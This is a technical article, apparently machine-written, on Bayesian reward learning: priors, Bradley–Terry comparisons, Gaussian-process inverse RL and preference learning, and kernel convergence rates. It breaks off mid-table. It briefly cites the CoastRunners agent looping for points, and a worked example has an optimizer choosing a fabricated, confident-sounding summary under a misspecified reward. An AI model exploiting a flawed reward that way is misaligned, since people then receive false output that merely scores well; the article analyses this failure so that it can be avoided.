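# Gaussian-process and deep reward models as practical approximations of expressive priors over rewards

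## Learning a reward function as Bayesian inference

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses people's behaviour or judgements to estimate what they want, instead of relying on an objective that an engineer wrote by hand. The estimate is a reward model, a learned function that scores states, actions or responses. A second program, the optimizer, then searches for behaviour that scores well. Hand-written objectives go wrong even in games. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite CoastRunners, where an agent did not finish the course because a bug let it collect a high score by crashing round in circles.

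Many reward functions fit any given record of human choices, so every method of learning one has to favour some functions over others before any data arrive. In Bayesian statistics, this starting preference is called a prior. In principle, a prior could give some weight to every reward function that a computer can calculate, but nobody can run such a prior. Engineers instead use Gaussian processes (probability distributions over functions) or large neural networks, and whether these are good substitutes depends on what the prior was meant to do.

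### Evidence, prior and posterior

The evidence is mainly demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration is a record of a person doing the task. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the methods that use demonstrations into those that copy the behaviour directly and those that recover the objective behind it, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied IRL to over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh to estimate how much the drivers disliked each type of road and turn. In a comparison, a person picks the better of two options, such as two answers to the same question.

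Demonstrations leave a lot open. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so it "explains" every driver in Pittsburgh. Collecting more data does not remove the problem, since several reward functions can account for the same behaviour equally well even with unlimited demonstrations, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out. The natural response is to keep a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtained one from Bayes' rule:

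P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

Here R is a candidate reward function and D is the data. The prior, P(R), is the weight R has before any data. The observation model, or likelihood, P(D | R), is the probability that people would have behaved or judged as they did if R were what they wanted. The posterior, P(R | D), is the product of the prior and the likelihood, rescaled so that the weights of all candidates sum to one.

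IRL methods often assume a prior implicitly. Ramachandran and Amir proved that an earlier, non-Bayesian IRL algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, in which most states are likely to have rewards near zero, provided the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. Computing the whole posterior is much harder than finding its peak. Bajgar and colleagues approximated the posterior to do the first Bayesian IRL from raw pixels, and their hardest tests were two Atari games.

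### Two observation models

For demonstrations the standard choice is the maximum-entropy model. Ziebart and colleagues considered every probability distribution over paths that reproduces the average features of the demonstrated ones (miles of motorway, number of left turns) and took the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no further preference. Under it, when actions have predictable results, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of the total reward along it. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, state the same model action by action:

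P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a′)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. An action whose Q is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Under this model, people therefore choose almost deterministically when one action is worth much more than the others, and almost at random when the actions are worth about the same.

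Bayesian IRL mostly uses a close relative of the maximum-entropy model, in which Q is calculated as if the person behaves perfectly after the current action, and a coefficient β sets how reliably they pick the better action. The two models can give the same route different probabilities. If there are three equally good routes and two of them share their first road, the maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model splits the probability at the first junction, so the route that starts on its own road gets one half. On held-out taxi trips, the average log probability was −6.85 for the maximum-entropy model and −7.91 for the action-by-action model.

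For comparisons the usual observation model is Bradley–Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This applies the same exponential rule to a single choice between two options. The higher-reward option is chosen 73 percent of the time if the rewards differ by one and 88 percent if they differ by two, while equal rewards give even odds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this rule as the standard basis for the reward models behind chat assistants. Engineers fit these models by maximum likelihood, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only differences matter, a single score has no meaning by itself, and adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions.

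Both models make assumptions about people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists those behind Bradley–Terry: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference in reward matters, and judgements are independent across pairs and unaffected by who is judging. Annotators often violate these assumptions.

The harm from a misspecified likelihood varies. In ordinary regression, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) showed in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* that assuming normally distributed errors still leads to the right function when the errors are not normal. Reward learning has no such general guarantee. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of the human can produce a large error in the inferred reward. In the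 paper's experiments, however, the reward error shrank consistently as the human model improved.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant has written three summaries of a document, A, B and C, with A the shortest and C the longest. The designer has three hypotheses about what readers want, and gives brevity a prior weight of 0.60, accuracy 0.30 and courtesy 0.10. A reader then prefers B to A and B to C.

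| Candidate | Prior | Rewards of A, B, C | P(B over A) | P(B over C) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.60 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.118 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 1, 2, 0 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.193 | 0.60 |
| Courtesy | 0.10 | 1, 1, 2 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.04 |

The two probability columns come from the Bradley–Terry model. Each product is the prior times both probabilities, and dividing it by the sum of the products, about 0.325, gives the posterior. The two judgements doubled the weight on accuracy, which is now higher than the weight on brevity.

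Now suppose readers want accuracy, but the designer never thought of it and instead gave the same prior weight of 0.30 to "confident tone", which assigns rewards of 0, 1 and 0 to A, B and C. In twenty comparisons, ten for each pair, readers prefer B to A seven times and B to C nine times, about as often as a preference for accuracy would predict.

Brevity and tone predict the same result for B against C, so those ten judgements don't change the odds between them. For B against A, each vote for B multiplies the odds of tone over brevity by 2.7, and each vote for A divides them by 2.7. B won seven votes to three, a net of four, which multiplies the odds by about 55. Brevity started with twice the probability of tone, so the final odds are 27 to 1 in favor of tone. Tone then has a posterior probability of 96 percent, and courtesy has almost none. After a hundred comparisons in the same proportions,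 the odds of tone over brevity would exceed 200 million to one.

With more data, the answer became more confident but was still wrong. This does harm once the optimizer produces a fourth summary, D, which is confidently worded but made up. If tone gives D a reward of 3 and accuracy gives it −2, the optimizer will choose D.

The posterior doesn't reveal this problem, because it only compares the candidates with one another. Any misfit they all share cancels out when the weights are rescaled to sum to one. A separate check of fit would eventually catch the problem here. After a hundred comparisons, readers have preferred B to C 45 times out of 50, whereas tone predicts about 37.

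*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes the same failure in a robot arm. A person pushes the arm away because it is too close to their body. The robot's candidate objectives include distance from the table but not distance from people, and the push happens to change the arm's height, so the update makes the arm travel closer to the table. The paper's remedy is for the robot to learn little from inefficient pushes. If the person had wanted the arm lower, a straight push down would have taken less effort, so an inefficient push suggests that none of the candidate objectives is relevant. In data from twelve people, the efficiency measure was significantly higher for corrections to features the robot knew about.

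Kleijn and van der Vaart proved more generally that when the true distribution of the data lies outside the prior's support, the posterior concentrates on the member of the support closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, roughly the member that predicts the data best on average. The theorem needs conditions on how much prior weight lies near that member and on how complex the set of candidates is. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples where the usual support condition is not enough. Closeness is also measured only on the data that people supplied, so although tone was closest on A, B and C, the theorem does not imply that it is close on D.

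### What "broad prior" can mean

People who recommend a broad prior may mean any of several properties. Coverage is the range of functions a method can represent, called its hypothesis class. Weight is how much probability the prior gives each of those functions. Realizability means that the class contains the true reward function. A class can be enormous and still omit the true function. For example, a million reward functions that differ only in how they score tone and brevity would omit a true reward that depends on anything else. A class can also include the true function but give it so little weight that no realistic dataset would give it a high posterior probability.

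In the example, the number of comparisons accuracy needs to match tone depends on its prior weight. If accuracy is returned to the candidates with a millionth of tone's weight, comparisons of B with A don't change the ratio between them, since both predict the same result. Each comparison of B with C favours accuracy by 0.067 nats on average (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms), so accuracy needs about 200 of these comparisons to make up the initial difference of 13.8 nats. If tone started with 2 to the power 1,000 times the weight of accuracy, it would take about 10,000.

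Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves in two lines that, for a Bayesian mixture over a countable class, the total extra log loss compared with any member of the class is at most −log w, where w is that member's prior weight. The penalty for a small weight is therefore bounded, and enough informative data will outweigh it, but a weight of zero stays zero whatever the data.

### The universal prior

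The universal prior is meant to give every computable hypothesis a nonzero weight, with simpler hypotheses weighted more. The weight is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) uses the same form for environments. A reward function whose shortest program is 100 bits long gets a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The designer who forgot accuracy could not have left it out under this prior, assuming some program computes it, and its weight would depend only on the length of the shortest such program. If the true source of the data is among these hypotheses, the weighted mixture's predictions converge to the correct probabilities.

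No computer can carry this out. A program would first need a list of exactly the computable functions that are defined on every input, and no program can produce one. If a program could list them as f₁, f₂ and so on, then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and defined on every input, but it would differ from each fₙ at input n and so be missing from the list. A list is possible if it can include programs that may run forever, but then the mixture's predictions are computable only in the limit, meaning that a program can output guesses that converge to the prediction, but no one can ever tell how far off the current guess is.

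A cleverer method would not avoid this difficulty, because any program that predicts judgements will fail to learn some computable reward function. Sterkenburg traces the reason to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which also applies to comparisons. Suppose we show the program a fixed series of new pairs, and for each pair the judge prefers whichever option the program gave a probability of one half or less. The judge follows a computable rule, so a computable reward function describes these preferences, but the program never learns to predict them.

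The universal prior also does not fix problems with the observation model. Armstrong and Mindermann considered a program that must infer both a person's reward and how the person plans, because nobody knows how the person's wants turn into actions. Very simple explanations then fit the behaviour perfectly. In one, the person wants exactly the actions they take and picks them greedily. In another, the person wants the opposite and is perfectly anti-rational. In a third, the person has no wants and follows a fixed habit. Each takes barely more code than the behaviour itself, so a preference for short programs does not rule them out, and a sensible account of the person's biases and goals is likely to be longer. The argument is partly informal, since it assumes a reasonable programming language. Still, a universal prior over rewards can only help after someone has chosen an observation model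 on other grounds.

### Three tests of a good approximation

Sterkenburg notes that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to the universal prior under some choice of universal programming language and running-time limits. Calling a practical model an approximation is therefore not very informative unless the claim includes a condition the model could fail to meet. There are three candidates for this condition.

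A model passes the coverage test if it can represent the same reward functions as the expressive prior, or come arbitrarily close to them. This is the easiest test to pass, and passing it guarantees little, because a model can represent a reward function accurately yet give it a millionth of the weight that the expressive prior does.

The weight test is whether the model and the universal prior give similar probabilities to the same reward functions. The universal prior depends on the choice of programming language. Switching languages changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large, so two universal priors can rank the same pair of reward functions in opposite orders.

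To pass the prediction test, the two posteriors need only agree about the options that the optimizer will consider. This can be enough because, as Ramachandran and Amir showed, the policy that does best on average over the posterior is the one that is optimal for the posterior mean reward. Two priors that lead to the same mean reward for those options will therefore produce the same behaviour, however much they differ elsewhere.

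Agreement on the training data is much weaker evidence. If accuracy and tone have equal prior weight in the example with twenty comparisons, and brevity and courtesy are left out, accuracy ends with about 70 percent of the posterior. The predicted probability that B is preferred to A stays at 73 percent, as with tone alone, and the probability for B over C rises only from 73 to 84 percent. But the mean reward of the invented summary D falls from 3 to about −0.5, while B's rises from 1 to 1.7, so the optimizer now picks B.

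## Fitting a Gaussian-process reward model

The designer in the summary example had to list every candidate reward, and the problem came from one that was missing from the list. A Gaussian process (GP) doesn't require a list. It is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. The designer specifies the prior by choosing which facts about a state the reward may depend on, and then choosing a kernel, which is a formula for how strongly the rewards at two points should agree.

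Levine and colleagues applied the idea to demonstrations in 2011, in a method called GPIRL. Most earlier IRL methods scored a state with a weighted sum of features, which cannot express a rule such as "driving fast is good, except near the police". GPIRL can learn such rules without hand-coded exceptions.

### From features to a reward function

The first step is to describe each state by a list of numbers, called its features. For a driver, these might be speed, lane and the distance to the nearest police car. Two states with the same features always get the same reward, so the choice of features limits which reward functions the model can represent. If the summaries had features for length and tone but none for accuracy, a GP with any kernel would give the invented summary D the same reward as a true one of the same length and tone.

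Next comes the prior. Before any data the mean reward is zero everywhere, and this kernel gives the covariance between the rewards of two states x and x′:

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σₖ λₖ (xₖ − x′ₖ)²)

Here xₖ is the value of feature k, λₖ is that feature's relevance weight, and β is the prior variance of the reward. Suppose two states differ by one unit in a single feature. If that feature has a weight of 1, the states' rewards have a prior correlation of 0.61. A weight of 4 lowers the correlation to 0.14, so the rewards can differ almost freely, while a weight of 0.01 raises it to 0.995, so the feature hardly matters. GPIRL learns the weights along with the reward.

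A large map may have thousands of states, so GPIRL gives a free reward value only to some of them, the inducing points. Levine and colleagues used every state that the demonstrations visited, plus random extra states up to a chosen number. Every other state gets the GP's conditional mean, which is the average reward it would have given the values at the inducing points:

r = K_ru K_uu⁻¹ u

The vector u holds the rewards at the inducing points. The matrix K_uu holds the kernel values between pairs of inducing points, and K_ru holds those between states and inducing points. With a single inducing point, the formula multiplies its reward by each state's correlation with it. If that reward is 10, a state with a correlation of 0.61 gets 6.1, and a very different state gets almost nothing. States unlike any in the demonstrations therefore get rewards near zero. Zero is not always a cautious default,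 because an optimizer will favor unfamiliar states if all the familiar ones have negative rewards.

The last step is to search for the inducing values u and the kernel settings θ (β and all the λₖ) that maximize

log P(D | r) − ½ uᵀK_uu⁻¹u − ½ log |K_uu| − (n/2) log 2π + log P(θ)

where n is the number of inducing points. The demonstration term, log P(D | r), is the log probability of the recorded actions under the maximum-entropy model, so the program has to solve the planning problem again for each reward it tries. The next three terms are the GP log marginal likelihood, and log P(θ) is a prior on the kernel settings.

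The marginal likelihood favours simple explanations, as an example with two inducing points shows. Let β be 1, and compare a kernel under which the points are nearly indistinguishable (correlation 0.99) with one under which they are unrelated (correlation 0). If both points have a reward of 1, the first kernel scores about 2.5 nats higher. If the rewards are 1 and −1, it scores about 97 nats lower. A feature therefore gets a high relevance weight only when explaining the demonstrations requires different rewards for points that differ in that feature. Simplicity here means smoothness and few relevant features, whereas the universal prior favours short programs.

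### Penalties, cost and local optima

GPIRL also optimizes the outputs u, which in ordinary GP regression are fixed measurements. The optimizer can therefore shrink every reward towards zero while making all the inducing points perfectly correlated. The determinant |K_uu| then goes to zero, −½ log |K_uu| goes to infinity, and the score rises without limit even though the reward doesn't explain the demonstrations.

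Levine and colleagues prevented this collapse in two stages. They first assumed a little noise in the positions of the inducing points, which keeps any two of them from correlating perfectly as long as at least one feature has a positive weight. They then added the penalty −½ tr(K_uu⁻²) to log P(θ). When an eigenvalue of K_uu falls to 0.01, the determinant term adds 2.3 nats but the penalty subtracts 5,000, so collapse no longer raises the objective. A further penalty, −Σ log(λₖ + 1), pushes the relevance weights towards zero. Like any other part of the prior, it encodes a preference about rewards, and Levine and colleagues chose its form because it gave the best results.

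Most of the computation depends on the number of inducing points, n, because each step of the search inverts K_uu, and the work of inversion grows with the cube of n. A 32-by-32 grid has 1,024 states, so using 128 of them as inducing points instead of all of them would reduce that work by a factor of 512. The number needed depends on the complexity of the reward. Two well-placed points are enough for a reward with two constant regions, but nobody knows in advance where to put them, so in practice the points have to cover the feature space.

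The search can also stop at a local optimum, because the objective is generally not convex when the kernel settings are being learned. The problem is worse with a second kernel that Levine and colleagues designed for rewards with sharp thresholds. This kernel first passes each feature through an S-shaped curve, which stretches the region around the threshold and squeezes the rest. If the curve becomes steep before its centre reaches the right place, the gradient vanishes and the centre stays where it is. A few random restarts dealt with this in their tests.

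### What is Bayesian here and what is not

In GPIRL, the prior over functions and the likelihood together determine how complex the reward should be. GPIRL returns only the most probable combination of reward and kernel settings, whereas a fully Bayesian method would average over all combinations, weighted by their posterior probability. It also treats the rewards between inducing points as having no variance, because the exact integral has no closed form. On a new map, it uses only the GP's mean.

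Ignoring the posterior's spread can change what an optimizer picks. If "confident tone" had 60 percent of the posterior in the summary example and accuracy had 40 percent, an optimizer that used only the most probable reward would pick the invented summary D, while one that used the posterior mean would pick B.

Levine and colleagues point out that a GP's variance could support a "conservative" policy that avoids states with uncertain rewards, or could show an expert where more demonstrations would help. The variance that GPIRL discards would only partly serve these purposes, because it is close to zero at the inducing points even though a handful of demonstrations leaves the rewards there quite uncertain.

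### Tests on a grid and on a highway

The first test was objectworld, a 32-by-32 grid scattered with objects that each have an inner and an outer colour. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and 30 percent of the time it moves in a random direction instead. A square is good if it lies within three cells of outer colour 1 and within two cells of outer colour 2, bad if it meets only the first condition, and neutral otherwise. All other colours are distractors.

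No weighted sum of "near colour 1" and "near colour 2" fits this reward. A square near only colour 1 has negative reward, so the first weight must be negative. A square near only colour 2 has zero reward, so the second weight must be zero. The sum for a square near both is then negative, but its reward is positive.

Levine and colleagues gave each method between 4 and 128 eight-step example paths, and repeated every test on eight random grids. They computed the best policy for the learned reward and measured how much less true reward it earned than the best possible policy. They did this on the original grid and on four new ones with the objects in different places, where a method that had only memorized good squares would fail.

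With 16 or more paths, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true one, even though 16 paths contain only 128 actions on a grid of 1,024 squares. With 32 paths, its accuracy also held up as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12. Only two of the 24 distance features matter with 12 colours, so the relevance weights were filtering out the irrelevant ones. Linear maximum-entropy IRL improved with more data but still performed worse than GPIRL, as did FIRL, an earlier method by the same three researchers that builds its own nonlinear features. Because FIRL assumes a perfect expert, it treated the expert's random mistakes as preferences and learned an overly complicated reward that made them optimal.

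These conditions favoured GPIRL. The demonstrations came from the maximum-entropy model that the method assumes, the supplied features included the two that define the reward, and the threshold kernel used for the distance features suits a reward made of flat regions. Levine and colleagues also say that they chose the tasks to be hard for linear methods, and that they would expect maximum-entropy IRL to do about as well as GPIRL with good linear features.

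The highway test relaxed one of these conditions by using human drivers. The agent drives on a three-lane road at up to four times the speed of the traffic. It was meant to drive as fast as possible, but never above twice the traffic's speed within two car lengths of a police vehicle. With simulated demonstrations and discrete features, GPIRL was only modestly better than the other methods on the training road, but much better on new roads. The other methods had found rewards that worked on the training road but depended on the wrong features.

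With between 2 and 16 human demonstrations, GPIRL performed about as well as with simulated ones and again came closest to the intended policy. Levine and colleagues took this as a sign that the maximum-entropy model describes human error reasonably well. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the drivers were following a simple rule in a simulator, and people who act on their own mixed motives may make different mistakes.

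### A convex variant

Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, avoided local optima by changing the likelihood. In their simplest version, the rewards of all states have a joint normal prior with mean μ and covariance Σ, and the expert always acts optimally. A reward then has likelihood one if it makes every observed action optimal and zero if it does not. Optimality amounts to a set of linear inequalities in the rewards, so finding the most probable reward means minimizing

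½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

subject to those inequalities. This is a convex quadratic program, and any local minimum is also the global one.

However, the result depends heavily on the prior mean μ, because the program returns the reward closest to μ that is consistent with the behaviour. If μ were zero, the program would return a reward of zero everywhere, which is uninformative, or the closest reward to it that the inequalities allow. This version also requires the expert's action in every state, and one mistake by the expert can exclude the true reward.

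Qiao and Beling used a separate GP for the reward of each action to handle partial and noisy data. They turned each observed choice into a set of comparisons, in which the chosen action probably has a higher Q value (expected total reward) than each alternative. Finding the most probable reward is still a convex problem when the kernel settings are fixed. In gridworld tests, this GP method reached the teacher's goal more often than an early linear IRL method, especially when there were few observations. An agent also learned faster from the GP method's rewards, taking 35 seconds to find a policy on a 30-by-30 grid, compared with 75 seconds using the linear method's rewards. In a second test, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The method had data on the teacher's behaviour in only half of the states, and the resulting policy performed about as well as the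 teacher's.

### Learning from comparisons

The treatment of choices as comparisons comes from Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*. They put a GP prior on an unobserved value f(x) for each item x and assumed that a person compares noisy versions of these values. If the noise on each item is normal with standard deviation σ, then

P(v preferred to u) = Φ((f(v) − f(u)) / (√2 σ))

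where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probit model is a close cousin of Bradley–Terry, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one.

The exact posterior is not normal, so Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation. They first find the most probable values of f, which is a convex problem for a given kernel. They then fit a normal distribution centered there, with a covariance that matches the curvature of the log posterior at that point. This also yields an estimate of the evidence, the probability of the comparisons averaged over all functions f, and they choose σ and the kernel settings to maximize it. GPIRL optimizes the rewards and the kernel together, whereas Chu and Ghahramani average over the rewards before choosing the kernel, which removes the problem that GPIRL needed penalties to prevent.

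The approximation can be close to exact even with a single comparison. In the smallest possible case, two items have independent prior values of variance 1, σ is 1, and a person prefers the first item. The most probable values are then 0.36 and −0.36, and each variance falls from 1 to 0.83. The approximation gives a 65 percent chance that the person would prefer the first item again, compared with an exact probability of two thirds. A third item that nobody has compared, with a prior correlation of 0.9 with the winner and none with the loser, gets a value of 0.32.

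Unlike GPIRL, this method uses the spread when it predicts. The chance that r beats s is

Φ((μ_r − μ_s) / √(2σ² + V))

where μ_r and μ_s are the posterior means and V is the posterior variance of the difference between the two values. With σ at 1 and means that differ by 2, the prediction is 92 percent if the values are known exactly. If V is 6, it falls to 76 percent. Missing data therefore pull the predictions towards even odds.

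Chu and Ghahramani tested the method on five standard regression datasets, using the numerical targets to decide which item in each pair should win. Its error was significantly lower than that of a support vector machine, the usual method at the time, on three of the five. Adding a relevance weight for each feature, which also takes data to learn, had mixed effects. On Boston house prices (700 training pairs, 13 features), the weights cut the error from 12.9 to 10.4 percent. On a chemical dataset with only 100 pairs and 27 features, the error rose from 14.4 to 16.6 percent, a difference about as large as the spread between trials.

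The method's running time grows with the cube of the number of distinct items but barely depends on the number of comparisons. In a test with 201 documents, going from 100 to 1,000 comparisons hardly changed the running time. The method therefore suits settings where people compare the same few options many times.

### Choosing which question to ask

One comparison yields at most one bit of information, so it pays to choose the pairs well. Chu and Ghahramani left this as future work. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, worked out how to do it for a robot that shows a person two movements and asks which is better. The robot picks the pair with the highest expected information gain:

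information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | f)]

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer is. The formula separates two kinds of uncertainty that can produce the same prediction. Suppose the model predicts even odds for each of two pairs of movements. In the first pair, the movements are known to be equally good, so the answer is random and gives no information about the reward. In the second, the posterior is split between rewards that strongly favour one movement and rewards that strongly favour the other. The person will find this question easy, and the answer gives nearly one bit of information. A model that kept only its most probable reward could not distinguish these cases.

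Since comparisons reveal only differences in reward, Bıyık and colleagues also altered the kernel so that one arbitrary reference point always has a reward of zero. This does not rule out any preference.

In simulated driving and throwing tasks, the GP predicted held-out answers better than a linear model when the true reward was quadratic. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster at first, but the GP caught up. The researchers then asked ten people to teach a robot arm a form of mini-golf. Each person privately assigned scores from 2 to 9 to eight targets, and the robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. A linear reward in speed and angle peaks at the edge of the range, so it cannot represent a preference for a target in the middle.

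After 15 questions per method, the actively trained GP predicted 74 percent of each person's answers to new questions, compared with 62 percent for both the actively trained linear model and a GP trained on random questions. People rated the resulting shots 6.9 out of 9 for the active GP, 5.1 for the random GP and 3.4 for the linear model. The percentages are rough because each person answered only five test questions, but the ratings show the same advantage. The GP's flexibility and the active choice of questions both contributed, since dropping either one lowered both accuracy and ratings.

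### Recent use in robotics

GP preference learning is still used for tasks like these. *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover* (2025) describes a robot that hands objects to people and tunes its handover settings from their comparisons, using the same probit likelihood and Laplace approximation. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the framework to people who cannot tell two similar options apart and to people with several conflicting goals.

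In *Towards Uncertainty Unification*, Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2025) let people rate their confidence in each choice on a four-level scale from "very confident" to "very uncertain". A less confident answer gets a larger noise value in the probit model, which makes the estimated rewards of the two options closer. People use these words differently, so a calibration stage first shows each person pairs of options with known rewards and records which level they choose for each reward gap. The method also reduces the GP's variance near options the person has already judged, with a larger reduction when the person was confident.

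In simulations, Peng and colleagues measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards. On a driving task with four features and 100 comparisons, the correlation was 0.88 for their method, 0.73 for Bıyık and colleagues' method and 0.40 for Chu and Ghahramani's. The comparison is a little uneven because the simulated users reported confidence levels that tracked the true gap in reward, so each answer carried more information than a plain choice.

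Peng and colleagues also criticize the variances that earlier methods produce. In a test about room temperature, they found that Chu and Ghahramani's method assigned zero variance to every temperature it had seen, even those that appeared in only one comparison. The Laplace formula doesn't imply this, since one comparison in the two-item case above lowers each variance only to 0.83. The zeros probably come from the implementation they tested.

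Eight people then tried the method on real robots. An arm carried a cup of coffee over a cluttered table and slowed down wherever the variance of the learned reward was high. The participants described this motion as "safer" and "more natural". A mobile robot that fetched an apple used the variance to decide when to stop asking questions. After twenty comparisons, people rated its behaviour 7.5 on average, against 5.3 for the method without confidence levels. When the robot could ask more questions while its variance remained high, the rating rose to 8.6. The method offers no gain for someone who answers "very confident" every time, since it then reduces to the older method.

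### When a Gaussian process is still the right choice

In the successful cases, the robots learned from 15 to about 100 answers, the reward depended on a few features that the designers understood, and the system needed the spread to choose a question, slow down or stop asking. Under these conditions, the kernel's strong assumptions make up for the missing data. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, likewise associate the success of GPs and linear models in active reward learning with low-dimensional problems.

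Gaussian processes are a poor fit for text. Each answer from a chat assistant is a new item, and exact inference takes about a million times as much computation for 20,000 answers as for 200. Inducing points can reduce this computation, but they don't provide features. Nobody knows a short list of numbers that captures whether an answer is accurate, helpful and kind, and Bıyık and colleagues note that their method still needs a feature design stage even for robot movements. Neural networks learn their own features, which is the main reason to accept their other drawbacks.

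The need for an uncertainty estimate is a weaker argument for GPs than it used to be. Zhou and Biyik track uncertainty in a small subspace of a neural network's weights, which lets them choose questions by information gain for neural reward models too. A GP is still simpler when there is little data and the features are good, but its variance and its estimate come from the same kernel, so a kernel that is wrong for the reward can make both wrong.

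## Checking what the kernel assumes

A wrong kernel is easy to miss because a Gaussian process with a common kernel can fit almost any set of demonstrations or comparisons. The kernel still affects how much data the fit takes and what rewards the model predicts for options that nobody has demonstrated or compared.

### Which rewards a kernel can reach

GPs do well on coverage. Fixing one of the kernel's two arguments at a point y leaves a function of the other argument. For the squared exponential, the bell-shaped kernel that GPIRL uses, this function is a bump centred at y. Adding bumps with different centres and heights gives more complicated functions. Micchelli, Xu and Zhang (2006), in *Universal Kernels*, call a kernel universal if such sums can come as close as we like to any continuous function, everywhere on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The squared exponential is universal,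 but a linear kernel is not, because a sum of linear functions is still linear.

A less obvious way to lose full coverage can arise in GPIRL, when a feature's relevance weight is exactly zero. The feature then drops out of the kernel, so no sum of bumps can vary with it. Any positive weight, however small, restores full coverage.

*Information Rates of Nonparametric Gaussian Process Methods* (van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2011) describes the same property in terms of the prior. A squared-exponential GP gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every continuous function, and with enough noisy measurements its posterior converges to the true function if that function is continuous. Such a GP passes the coverage test for continuous rewards. A universal kernel is unrelated to the universal prior, despite the similar name.

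### Why rough rewards take more data

A Gaussian-process prior can give a reward function a positive but tiny probability. An example with three states, whose single feature has the values 0, 1 and 2, shows this for two reward functions, a flat one (1, 1, 1) and a zigzag (1, −1, 1). The length-scale of a squared-exponential kernel is the distance at which the correlation between two states' rewards falls to 0.61. With a variance of 1 and a length-scale of 1, the flat reward has about 430 times the prior density of the zigzag, a gap of 6.1 nats in log density. With a length-scale of 3, the gap is 342 nats.

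Suppose the zigzag is the true reward and people compare neighbouring states. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they pick the better state 88 percent of the time, whereas under the flat reward they would pick it half the time. Each comparison therefore favours the zigzag by 0.33 nats on average. Overcoming the flat reward's higher prior density takes about 19 comparisons at length-scale 1 and more than 1,000 at length-scale 3.

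Van der Vaart and van Zanten analyzed how a GP's error shrinks as the number n of noisy measurements of the function itself grows without limit. If the true function has only a limited number of derivatives, then under mild conditions the error of a squared-exponential GP with a fixed length-scale shrinks no faster than some power of 1/log n. If the error were proportional to 1/log n, halving it would require squaring the number of measurements, for example from 1,000 to a million. With a kernel matched to a function of one variable that has two derivatives, halving the error takes less than six times as much data.

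The Matérn family of kernels has a setting α for smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives that functions drawn from the prior have. For a true function of d variables with β derivatives, the error shrinks at the rate

n^(−min(α, β) / (2α + d))

Suppose the input dimension d and the function's smoothness β are both 1. Halving the error then takes 8 times as much data if the prior's smoothness α is 1, 16 times as much if α is ½, and 128 times as much if α is 3. The error shrinks fastest when the prior's smoothness matches the function's, as *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) also explains.

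*Asymptotic Bounds for Smoothness Parameter Estimates in Gaussian Process Interpolation* (2022) notes that a Matérn kernel that is too smooth does not slow the convergence of the posterior mean when measurements have no noise. This exception rarely applies to reward learning, because people's choices are noisy. None of these theorems covers choices directly, so the exact rates may not carry over to them, but the three-state example suggests that the penalty on rough rewards does carry over.

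The usual remedy is to shorten the length-scale as data accumulate. *Posterior contraction rates for banded approximations of Gaussian processes* (2026) sets it to n^(−1/(2α+d)), where α is now the smoothness of the true function. With one feature and α = 1, the length-scale shrinks to a tenth when the amount of data grows a thousandfold. The designer of a reward model doesn't know α, though. One solution, which van der Vaart and van Zanten point to, is to put a suitable prior on the length-scale and average over it.

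### One observation and two length-scales

Smoothness also determines how far away an observation affects the predicted reward. Suppose a model has one feature x, a prior mean of 0 and a kernel variance of 1, and a noise-free measurement gives a reward of 1 at x = 0. With a length-scale of 1, the posterior mean at x is exp(−x²/2).

| x | Mean after reward 1, length-scale 1 | Mean after reward 1, length-scale 3 | Mean after reward −1, length-scale 1 | Standard deviation, length-scale 1 |
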